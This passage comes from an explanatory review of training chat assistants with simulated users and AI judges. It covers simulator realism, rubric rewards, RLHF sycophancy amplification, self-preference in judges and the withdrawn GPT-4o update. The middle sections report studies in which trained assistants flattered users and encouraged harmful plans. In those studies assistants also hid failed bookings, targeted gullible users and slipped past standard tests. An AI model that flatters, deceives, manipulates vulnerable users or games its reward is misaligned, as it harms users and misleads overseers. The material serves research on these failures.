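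Let $o_t$ be the conversation up to the user's message number *t*, and $a_t$ the assistant's reply. A user *U* with the goal *z* then writes the next message, $u_{t+1}$:

$$u_{t+1} \sim U(\cdot \mid z, o_t, a_t), \qquad o_{t+1} = (o_t, a_t, u_{t+1})$$

Training adjusts the assistant to raise the average score of its conversations. The assistant is never given *z*, so it has to infer the user's goal or ask about it. Replacing a person with a simulator changes *U*, which changes how often each kind of conversation occurs and therefore which replies get the highest average score.

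A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the assistant hold several conversations from the same starting point and compares each conversation's score with the group's average. It then makes replies from above-average conversations more likely and replies from below-average ones less likely.

Suppose an assistant gives the wrong cause for a dense sourdough loaf, and 30% of real bakers object but only 2% of simulated ones do. If the conversations are split into groups of five, 90% of the groups with simulated bakers would contain no objection, compared with 17% of those with real bakers. An assistant trained with the simulated bakers would get little practice at recovering from a wrong answer.

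### An experiment that changes only the simulator

Joseph Suh and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, measured the effect of the simulator in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, with different simulators and kept everything else the same. The four main simulators all used the same Qwen model with 14 billion parameters:

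- Prompt only: the model follows instructions to play a user and writes every message.
- Real opening: a person's first message from WildChat starts the conversation, and the prompted model writes the rest.
- Personas: the conversation also starts with a real message, but the prompt often adds a persona, such as a careless typist or an impatient user who answers questions with "just guess".
- Fine-tuned: the conversation starts with a real message, and a model trained on the human side of 268,636 WildChat conversations writes the rest.

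Each conversation had at most five user messages. Two AI judges, Qwen3-32B and Mistral Small 3.1, were given the user's goal and scored how well the assistant had met it from 0 to 10. The average of the two scores was the reward. When the simulated users had personas, every conversation in a GRPO group used the same persona, because otherwise a good reply could score below the group's average just because its user was impatient.

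### What people preferred

The team then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two anonymous assistants side by side. In each of at least five turns, participants picked the better reply, and the conversation continued from there. A tie counted as half a win.

| Assistant | Opponent | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with prompt-only simulator | Original assistant | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
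| Trained with fine-tuned simulator | Original assistant | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator | Trained with prompt-only simulator | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training an assistant with the fine-tuned simulator benefited people modestly, but training with the prompt-only simulator had no measurable benefit. Participants often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as more personal and attentive to context, though they sometimes found its responses too long. They found the assistant trained with the prompt-only simulator thorough but often stiff and heavy on bullet points.

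The prompt-only simulator invented its opening messages, while the fine-tuned one started from real messages, so the human study can't show how much of the benefit came from the openings. The team didn't run human tests of the assistants trained with the other two simulators.

### Openings, personas and size

WildBench, an automatic test, separates these effects better. Its 1,024 tasks come from WildChat conversations that were not in the public dataset. The assistant reads a conversation and writes the next reply, and judges check the reply against a list of about 11 items. Suh and colleagues used three judges that had no role in training: GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The assistant that satisfied more items won the task.

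The columns show which simulator an assistant trained with, and the rows show its opponent. The margin of error for each win rate is just under 3 points.

| Opponent | Prompt only | Real opening | Personas | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 55.4% | 59.9% | 61.3% | 68.4% |
| Prompt only | – | 55.2% | 56.6% | 63.9% |
| Real opening | 44.8% | – | 51.0% | 60.0% |
| Personas | 43.4% | 49.0% | – | 58.5% |
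| Fine-tuned | 36.1% | 40.0% | 41.5% | – |
| Checklist items satisfied | 53.6% | 56.6% | 57.7% | 61.5% |

The original assistant satisfied 51.1% of the checklist items. Real openings helped, but the fine-tuned simulator still beat a prompted one with the same openings on 60% of tasks, so the later messages also matter. Adding personas made no clear difference, since 51.0% is within the margin of error of an even split.

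Making the prompted simulator larger didn't help much either. With personas, a newer 32-billion-parameter model produced an assistant that won 52.3% of tasks against the one from the original 14-billion-parameter simulator, again too small a difference to show which is better. Among fine-tuned simulators, the 32-billion-parameter one produced a better assistant, which won 56.8% of tasks against the assistant from the 14-billion version and 75.0% against the original assistant. This fits the earlier finding that larger models write less like people when prompted to play a user, but more like people after fine-tuning on human messages.

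The fine-tuned simulator had the greatest advantage over the prompt-only one in open-ended tasks. The assistant trained with it satisfied 12.9 percentage points more checklist items in creative writing, 11.8 more in role-playing and 10.2 more in editing. There was no significant difference in math and coding. Those tasks usually have a correct answer, and talking with a more realistic user doesn't make a model better at finding it.

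### Tests with unfamiliar simulators

To check whether the assistants had learned tricks that work only on their own simulator, the team paired every assistant with every simulator, including a second fine-tuned one that none of the assistants had trained with. It was fine-tuned on later WildChat conversations, mostly with newer OpenAI models. The table gives the average score on a scale of 0 to 100. Scores are comparable only within a row, because some simulated users are easier to satisfy than others.

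| Simulator in the test | Original assistant | Trained with prompt only | Trained with real opening | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

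The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator had the highest score in every row, although its lead was negligible in the test with the prompt-only simulator. The assistant trained with the prompt-only simulator scored 20 points higher than the original when tested with that simulator, but only 12 points higher with either fine-tuned simulator, so a developer who tested it only with the prompt-only simulator would overestimate its progress.

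Even the 12-point gain overstates the benefit, because people didn't prefer that assistant to the original. One possible reason is that these scores and the training reward use the same grading method, so an assistant can raise its scores by learning what the judges score highly. Testing with simulators that weren't used in training can reveal whether an assistant has adapted too closely to one simulator, but it can't establish that people will notice an improvement.

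When a fine-tuned simulator played the user, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator also pulled further ahead of the one trained with the real-opening simulator as conversations went on. The gap stayed about the same when the prompted simulator played the user. This is probably because each realistic reply takes the conversation further from those the other assistant was trained on.

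### Training without a simulator

Developers who have real conversations can also train on them directly. Suh and colleagues tried this by giving the assistant real conversations up to some user message and rewarding only its next reply. On WildBench, this assistant beat the assistants trained with each of the three prompted simulators, winning 57% to 63% of tasks. It won 49.3% against the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, effectively a tie.

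A prompted simulator was therefore worse than no simulator. The evidence for the fine-tuned simulator comes from longer conversations, where the assistant trained with it scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher than the one trained without a simulator, whichever simulator played the user. WildBench can't measure this advantage well because the assistant replies only once, so asking a clarifying question can't lead to a better answer later. The team didn't test the simulator-free assistant with people.

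Fine-tuning the simulator also helped much less in a similar experiment at Google. Naous and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen assistant, using 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models as simulated users. The assistant satisfied 28.8% of WildBench items before training, 39.8% after training with a prompted simulator, and 40.6% after training with a fine-tuned one. When the Berkeley team repeated its own experiment with the same assistant, it scored 37.8% with the prompted simulator and 42.9% with the fine-tuned one.

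Both comparisons started conversations with real messages, so the openings don't explain why one gap is under 1 point and the other is 5. The Google simulators were smaller, but size may not explain much either. In the Berkeley experiment, a fine-tuned simulator with 7 billion parameters produced nearly as good an assistant as one with 14 billion. The Google assistant also received a score after every reply instead of one at the end, which could have affected the gap.

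### Why a low realism score can go with better training

These results seem to conflict with the customer-service study by Zhou and colleagues. UserLM-8b was trained on WildChat in much the same way as the Berkeley team's fine-tuned simulator, but it scored only 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, while the best prompted model scored 76.0.

The type of task probably explains much of this. A simulated customer on τ-bench has to follow detailed instructions and give the right order numbers, whereas someone chatting about a blog post has little to get wrong. The Berkeley team expects its own simulator to do poorly on τ-bench too, because it learned to work from a short goal and a conversation rather than pages of instructions.

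The simulator's training also matters. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, trained simulators on human conversations and on notes in which users recorded their thoughts while chatting. They then used reinforcement learning on role-play tasks, including 13 realistic behaviors such as shifting goals and refusing to clarify. The larger simulator, with 9 billion parameters, beat GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on the User-Sim Index. A simulator fine-tuned on human messages can therefore score well if it also learns to follow a role.

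Phan and colleagues also report that trained simulators better reproduce the difficulty of real customers. They compare a GPT-5.5 agent's success rates with simulators to a rate of 63.6% with people, exactly the rate the earlier study found for GPT-5.2. If the human figure comes from the older agent, the newer agent, rather than easier customers, could explain some of the higher success with commercial models as users.

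The User-Sim Index may also miss what matters for training. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) spoiled a simulator in ten ways, for example by telling it to approve broken work, pursue a different goal or favor one agent. They then checked whether existing measures reliably gave the spoiled versions lower scores. The behavioral part of the index detected none of the ten, and three other sets of measures detected five or six.

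That test used sessions where people built things like web apps and games, so the index might do better on the customer-service tasks it was designed for. Some failures can also make a simulator look more realistic. The unspoiled simulator wrote more messages than real users did, so cutting its conversations short made their length more realistic.

The Berkeley team likewise found that only some kinds of realism were associated with better training results. Simulators that matched people in message length, in meaning and in when they ended the conversation tended to produce better assistants. Matching people's capitalization or average word length didn't predict a better assistant. Prompted simulators almost never ended a conversation when a person would have.

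Task type seems to be the most important explanation, but no one has run the experiment that would settle it. Researchers would train one customer-service agent with UserLM-8b and another with a prompted model, then test both with real customers.

The closest evidence comes from Phan and colleagues, who trained agents on tasks including travel planning and customer service. Agents that practiced with the researchers' purpose-built simulator scored 29.5 on average, compared with 26.1 for those that practiced with GPT-5.5. They did better under all nine test simulators, none of which had been used in training. This suggests that the advantage of purpose-built simulators extends beyond open-ended chat, but simulators tend to resemble one another, and the agents were not tested with people.

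### People who were easier than the simulator

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on tasks such as booking travel, persuading someone and solving puzzles. Qwen3-32B played the user in training and GPT-4o in testing. Across eight kinds of task, the smaller model's average score rose from 0.29 to 0.53. Some of that gain came from an initial round of supervised fine-tuning on conversations in which GPT-4o had played both sides. The researchers also tested their assistants with people.

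People then replaced GPT-4o as the user in two games. In one, the assistant has to guess what the user is thinking of, a task that was not part of its training. Both models scored 78% with people. With GPT-4o, the smaller model scored 61% and the larger one 56%. The test has only 41 items, so the gaps are seven and nine games. In the other game, the assistant has to uncover the hidden twist in a story, and the smaller model's score rose from 0.18 with GPT-4o to 0.30 with people.

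People were better partners than GPT-4o because they wanted the assistant to succeed. GPT-4o mostly answered "Yes", "No" or "Maybe", while people gave hints, such as that an event happened "in the past, but not that far". On τ-bench, by contrast, agents usually did worse with people than with prompted simulators. Simulated users can therefore be easier or harder to work with than people, depending on the task.

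These results show that skills learned with a simulated user can work with people, but not how much the training helped, because nobody played the games with an untrained model. The Berkeley study included that comparison, so it is stronger evidence of a benefit to people.

### The case for simulated users

The main advantage of simulated users is scale. One run in the Berkeley experiment used about 100,000 conversations and took three days on eight graphics processors. Participants in the human study typically spent 78 seconds writing each message. At that pace, the writing alone for 100,000 conversations of five messages would take people about 10,800 hours and cost about $160,000 at the study's pay of $15 an hour. The developer would also need 320 people to be available every 15 minutes or so, because the assistant changes after each batch of conversations.

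Simulators also let researchers repeat an experiment under the same conditions, as the Berkeley team did in 16 training runs. They can spare people from talking to an unfinished assistant that might give offensive or harmful answers. The human study used finished assistants, but the researchers still passed every reply through a moderation filter and gave participants a button to report content.

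Training can take even less computing if the simulator also supplies the reward. Naous and colleagues found that using the simulated user's private ratings instead of a separate judge's cut the computing needed by more than half, and the resulting assistant did at least as well on WildBench. A fine-tuned simulator still depends on human conversations, but developers can reuse existing ones.

### How far the results reach

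All the assistants in these training experiments are small by current standards. The Berkeley team's had 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and a larger assistant may already have some of the conversational skills these models learned. The simulators ranked in the same order at both sizes, which makes a fluke less likely. But each combination of simulator and assistant had only one training run, so the margins of error don't cover chance differences between runs.

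The fine-tuned simulators, the real openings and WildBench all draw on the same source, WildChat, and the Berkeley team used only English conversations. The shared source gives the fine-tuned simulator an advantage on WildBench that it might not have with another group of users. The human study is a more independent test, but it covered only writing tasks.

Training conversations also stopped after five user messages. That limit covers 91% of WildChat conversations, but not long projects in which a user changes direction many times. The simulator could also become less realistic during training, because it learned how people respond to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the new assistant may start giving responses that those models never gave.

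Suh and colleagues suggest starting partway through real conversations and simulating only the next few messages, which would give the simulator less time to drift. But the assistant might then not learn to ask questions whose benefit appears only later. Developers could instead collect new human conversations with the improved assistant and retrain the simulator on them, though this would bring back some of the human work that simulation was meant to avoid.

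## When an AI's approval is the reward

An unrealistic simulated user gives an assistant practice in the wrong conversations, while the score determines which of the assistant's answers become more common. In the Berkeley experiment, models supplied both the user's replies and the score, so no person reacted to the assistant during training. A single judge applies the same biases to every answer, so an assistant that finds a way to earn undeserved points can earn them in every conversation.

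### From a constitution to a rubric

In December 2022, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, the best-known early form of AI feedback. The "constitution" was a short list of written principles. A model answered harmful requests, criticized its answers in light of a principle and rewrote them, and Anthropic fine-tuned it on the rewrites. A model then compared pairs of answers and picked the one that followed a principle better. These choices replaced human judgments of harmlessness in training the reward model, while people still judged helpfulness.

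Many current judges work from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular question. In the version that *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses, each criterion has a weight $w_k$. If $g_k$ is 1 when the judge considers a criterion met and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose a rubric for the dense sourdough loaf gives three points for naming a likely cause, two for asking about the water, and one for being supportive. A supportive answer that names a likely cause but doesn't ask about the water earns 4 of 6 points, or 0.67.

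One argument for written rules is that they keep human raters' biases out of the reward, but a judge has biases of its own. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score *J* as the sum of the answer's true quality, a bias term *B* and random noise ε:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$$

The noise in the judge's scores tends to average out over many answers, but the bias doesn't. An assistant can therefore raise its score by giving better answers or, in a form of reward hacking, by giving answers that the judge overrates.

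### How training magnifies a slight bias

Reinforcement learning with a reward model or a judge usually maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \frac{1}{\beta}\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer and π the model in training. The penalty is zero if the model answers exactly as it did at the start, and a larger β weakens it. The best possible model under this objective follows the formula that Ferbach and colleagues found for repeated selection by users, with β in place of the number of rounds. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, base their analysis on it:

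$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Suppose a baker wrongly believes that a metal spoon killed the sourdough starter. The starting model agrees in 20% of its answers and corrects the baker in the rest. The judge gives a correction 0.5 points for accuracy and an agreeing answer 0.7 points for warmth, a difference of 0.2. If rewards worked as they do in the reward model described earlier, the judge would prefer the agreeing answer to the correction only 55% of the time. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.2\beta}$:

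| β | Answers that agree with the baker |
|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

The judge in this example rewards accuracy, but it rewards warmth slightly more, and strong optimization turns that slight preference into near-certain agreement. The result also depends on the starting model. If that model agreed with the baker in only one of 1,000 answers, the share of agreeing answers at β = 10 would still be below 1%. As Shapira and colleagues point out, a model that is confident of the facts is largely protected.

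In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta looked for this effect in real training. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge favor sycophantic answers. Claude Opus then wrote two rubrics for each value, one emphasizing the value and one emphasizing its opposite. The instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but the social harmony rubric still rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

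The team trained Llama 3.2 3B with each rubric and measured how often it agreed with claims it should have challenged. The gap between the two kinds of rubric grew throughout training:

| Training steps | Gap in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 points |
| 250 | 1.1 points |
| 500 | 1.7 points |
| 1,000 | 2.9 points |

By the end, the rate was 39.9% with the rubrics that emphasized a value and 36.9% with their opposites, compared with 37.9% for a neutral judge. The direction was the same for all 20 values, but the effect was modest and the team had searched for values that would produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, some gaps were positive and others negative. A developer who writes "be supportive" into a rubric therefore risks some extra sycophancy, but the experiment can't show how often this happens in commercial training.

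### Simulated users who reward harm

A simulated user's approval can be a much worse reward than a rubric. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model with safety training, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

They used Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), named after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses. Instead of pairs of answers, KTO needs only single answers labeled good or bad, which is the kind of feedback that chatbot users give. Let *s* be the logarithm of how much more likely the new model is to give an answer than the old one, and let *z* be a measure of how far the new model has moved overall. Apart from weights that balance the two kinds of label, KTO raises

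$$\sigma(c\,(s - z)) \text{ for a thumbs-up}, \qquad \sigma(c\,(z - s)) \text{ for a thumbs-down}$$

where *c* is a constant and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. Approved answers become more likely and disapproved ones less likely. The function flattens out at both ends, so an answer that has already moved a long way has little further effect.

In each round of training, the latest version of the assistant held thousands of conversations, and another model rated them from the user's point of view. The highest-rated sixteenth counted as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. KTO then used these labels to update the assistant for the next round. In three of the four settings, the rater was also Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the assistant was trained to get high ratings from a copy of the model it started as. In the action-advice setting, the rater was GPT-4o-mini.

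| Setting | Situation | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user wants support for a harmful plan | To encourage it, for example by telling a chef in recovery that a little heroin was fine |
| Booking assistance | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error | To claim success, ignore the failure or cast doubt on the trip |
| Action advice | The user is unsure about a risky step | To play down the danger, for example of skipping a drug after an organ transplant |
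| Political questions | The user's question reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, even with political violence |

Before training, the assistant behaved well except in some of its action advice. The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. When the trained models could reason privately, a few wrote about manipulating the user, but most came up with reasons why the rewarded behavior was right.

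### Harm aimed at 2% of users

In those runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behavior. For therapy conversations, where this is least realistic, Williams and colleagues also tried populations in which most users preferred sound advice and as few as 2% were "gameable", meaning they rewarded harmful answers. The assistant had notes from earlier conversations that hinted at the user's character.

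The trained assistant gave harmful answers to the gameable users and behaved normally with the others. In one test, a chef named Mateo admitted to shouting at a colleague and snapping at his wife. When the notes described him as independent, the assistant praised his courage and offered to explore the causes of his anger. When they described him as gullible, it told him his staff were weak and his wife should be more submissive.

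The reward explains this pattern. Suppose a harmful answer earns one point from a gameable user and loses one with anybody else. Giving it to everyone would lose an average of 0.96 points per conversation, while giving it only to the gameable 2% would gain an average of 0.02. Training can reinforce the targeted behavior despite this small gain because the algorithm receives the notes and the rating together.

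In further experiments, the assistant learned to target users by arbitrary traits, by subtle differences in their first message, or by something they revealed only in their second, though it sometimes had slightly more trouble telling the groups apart. Half of the users in these runs were gameable, so the results don't show that a model can learn to identify a rare group from faint clues.

### Safety data and filters

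Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixing standard safety data into every round of training, did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when that data made up 75% of the total.

The second was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The team tried a plain instruction, a list of principles in the style of Constitutional AI, and a five-point harm scale, with anything rated above 2 removed. In a fourth version, they kept the harmful conversations as examples of what to avoid. The filters often reduced the harm, but none was clearly the best.

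In therapy talk and political questions, the filter recognized most of the harmful conversations, but the assistant still became harmful after training only on the borderline ones that passed. Google DeepMind similarly found that deleting examples of a habit didn't remove it. If slightly worse answers consistently get better ratings, the assistant may learn to give worse answers in general, beyond the examples it was trained on.

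In booking assistance and action advice, the filter missed much of the harm. It stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, which users would eventually have discovered. The assistant instead learned to talk users out of booking, so there was no failed booking for them to discover. For example, when the tool failed for a user who wanted a film festival pass, the assistant said that reading subtitles could be tiring and suggested starting with a shorter film or a trailer.

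### Tests that missed the change

The team also ran public tests on the trained models, two for sycophancy and one for toxic language. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
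| Booking assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Action advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The tests detected part of the change in two cases, therapy talk with only gameable users and political questions, but missed it in the others. The model that had learned to target 2% of users scored slightly better than the original, because none of the test prompts contained the clues that set off its harmful behavior. Safety data produced the best scores even though it had barely reduced the harm in therapy talk, so a developer who relied on these tests would have chosen the wrong remedy.

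Part of the difficulty is defining sycophancy. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identified five ways of measuring it, such as asking "Are you sure?" after a correct answer or giving the user a persona with known opinions. They treat different behavior as sycophantic, and most would not count lying about a hotel booking. None of the tests the paper reviewed measured whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

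### Whether the result was built in

Critics can object that Williams and colleagues trained an assistant on users they had created to reward harm, then found that it did harm. The team accepts that these users don't represent people in general, but argues that a small minority of such users is enough to cause the problem. It also argues that real feedback has the same flaws, because people like to hear that they are right, rate an answer before its consequences appear, and can't see everything the assistant does. Some may reward bad behavior on purpose. The team adds that this result wasn't guaranteed, since the assistant started out with safety training and had to come across the harmful answers by chance.

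This is a good defense of the booking result, because a user doesn't have to be gullible to give a thumbs-up after reading that a restaurant table is reserved. The result for the 2% depends more on the experimental design, since notes that describe a user as gullible are a much clearer signal than most real conversations provide. The experiments show what training on gameable feedback does to a model, but they can't show how much of that feedback real users give.

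They also leave open how well the result applies to a separate AI judge. An assistant usually knows nothing about who will grade it, so it can't adjust to each grader as it did to Mateo. But if there is only one judge, it doesn't need to, because that judge's weaknesses are present in every conversation.

### The same amplification with human raters

RLHF amplifies bias in human ratings by the same mechanism. For a prompt in which the user states a false belief, let *p* be the share of the starting model's answers that agree. Shapira and colleagues show that training changes this share by

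$$\Delta p = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average over corrections. Sycophancy therefore increases whenever $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$.

With weak optimization, this usually means agreeing answers have the higher average reward, but with strong optimization, a few very high scores can matter more. Suppose all corrections score 0, while 99% of agreeing answers score −0.1 and 1% score 3. Agreeing answers then score lower on average than corrections. If 20% of answers agree at the start, that share falls very slightly under weak optimization (β = 0.1) but rises to 55% under strong optimization (β = 2).

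The bias in the reward comes from pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other offers a correction. If the reward model can represent the raters' preferences exactly, it favors agreement on average when the mean log-odds of preferring the agreeing answer across those pairs is positive. A majority preference for agreement isn't enough to guarantee this. If raters prefer agreement by 60 to 40 in nine pairs but correction by 99 to 1 in the tenth pair, the mean is slightly negative, and the reward favors correction on average.

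To see how often reward models favor agreement, the team added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them all. The corrections had the higher average score on most prompts, but the agreeing answers did on roughly 30% to 40%.

The direction of the gap also predicted how optimization would change sycophancy. When the team sampled several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, taking more samples increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward favored agreement and reduced it on the others.

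In theory, the developer can prevent the increase by subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with a false belief. In the metal spoon example, a penalty of 0.2 would cancel the judge's bias and keep agreement at 20% for any β. Shapira and colleagues prove that the right penalty changes the trained model as little as possible, but they didn't train a model with it. The penalty also requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and an assistant could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

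They suspect that the bias is worse when people rate answers to their own questions, because a person who holds the mistaken belief is likely to prefer the answer that shares it. This is still a conjecture, but chatbot users do rate answers to their own questions when they click thumbs-up.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI tried real user ratings as a reward in an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. It finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by then, according to OpenAI's first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

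The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes such as fresher data and changes to the use of memory. Each change looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

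OpenAI's tests before the release didn't stop it. The automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive user response. Its release process had no specific test for sycophancy.

The episode supports two of the findings by Williams and colleagues, that ratings from real users can push a model toward sycophancy and that ordinary tests can miss it. It provides no evidence that the model singled out vulnerable users. It is also weaker evidence about cause than their experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of the update with and without the user ratings.

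The main signal that had limited sycophancy came from the same kind of training, so the choice and weighting of rewards matter as well as their source. The goblin habit, for instance, came from a reward for playful style unrelated to user ratings.

### Judges that favor their own answers

A model that serves as a judge also tends to overrate answers like its own. Measuring this requires some care, because a judge that ranks its own answer first may be right. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, therefore compared how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models answered 620 questions from practicing doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers without knowing who had written them. For each answer, the bias is

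$$\text{bias} = \text{average rank from the seven other judges} - \text{rank from its own model}$$

A bias of 1 means that the model placed its own answer one position higher than the others did. The average was 1.22.

| Model | Average rank of its answers | Bias toward its own answers | Competitors it ranked below itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 2.22 | 93.7% |
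| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 1.24 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | 0.73 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 0.68 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 0.65 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 0.32 | 18.8% |

All eight models favored their own answers, including the two Qwen models, whose answers were the weakest. The size of the bias is harder to compare between models. Claude Opus 5's bias looks moderate, but it couldn't have been much higher than 1 because the other judges already ranked its answers about second on average.

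Removing the grading criteria left the average bias about the same, at 1.26. Revealing each answer's author to the judges reduced it by only 0.09, so hiding names doesn't prevent the bias. The judges may be responding to a familiar style, or to medical claims that they would also make. The doctors' review was unfinished, so the rankings can't show which judges were closest to expert opinion.

Tasks with checkable answers rule out the possibility that a judge is simply right about its own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had models judge whether code passed tests whose results a program had already established. They counted how often a judge passed code that had really failed, and calculated

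$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{share of unrelated models' failures that it passes}}$$

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 20 for GPT-5, and 0.8 for the largest Qwen model. Because 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct, its ratio compares two small error rates and can be very large even when the difference between them is small. Some of GPT-5's own failures were also harder to spot, but among code of similar difficulty, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three groups, though it was zero in the easiest. On medical conversations, where the criteria are more subjective, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points too many out of 100, relative to a panel of judges.

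Panels of models from several companies reduced self-preference bias but did not remove it. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reports that having judges score several aspects of an answer separately reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average.

### When the judge also wrote the training data

The bias can extend to other models that learned from the judge. A judge can overrate a student model because the judge, or a related model, wrote the student's training data, an effect that Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call preference leakage in *Preference Leakage*. This connects the data loop with the feedback loop.

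The team fine-tuned copies of one base model on answers to 30,000 prompts, with a different teacher model writing the answers for each copy. The teachers then judged these students against one another. The leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under both teachers, averaged over the two students. For example, if each student wins 60% of the comparisons judged by its own teacher and 40% of those judged by the other, its average is 50% and the score is 20%.

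With GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash as the teachers and Mistral-7B as the base model, the score depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the data:

| Relationship between judge and data writer | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data writer had learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

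The score was much lower in two cases. It was close to zero when GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were the teachers, and 5.2% when the teachers only chose between pairs of answers and the student learned from their choices. An AI judge therefore seems to pass on less of its preferences than a model that writes the training examples.

The judges could barely recognize their students' answers, but a small classifier correctly identified the student behind an answer 82% of the time. In a later test, rewriting the answers to change their style reduced the GPT–Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%. Both results suggest that judges respond to stylistic traces, even when they can't identify the source.

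These studies measure bias in evaluation, and its effect in training may differ. If a judge adds the same bonus to all of an assistant's answers, the bonus cancels out in GRPO, which compares the answers with one another. But if some answers resemble the judge's own more than others do, training rewards the resemblance. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking, but they didn't test this.

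### What human feedback gets wrong

Human verdicts are biased too, though the bias varies a lot with who judges and how. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI grader measure how strongly each answer in three public datasets of human preferences endorsed the user's claims. The grader had matched the majority label of three researchers on 92% of a test set.

| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Preferred answer less agreeable |
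|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF, paid crowd workers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
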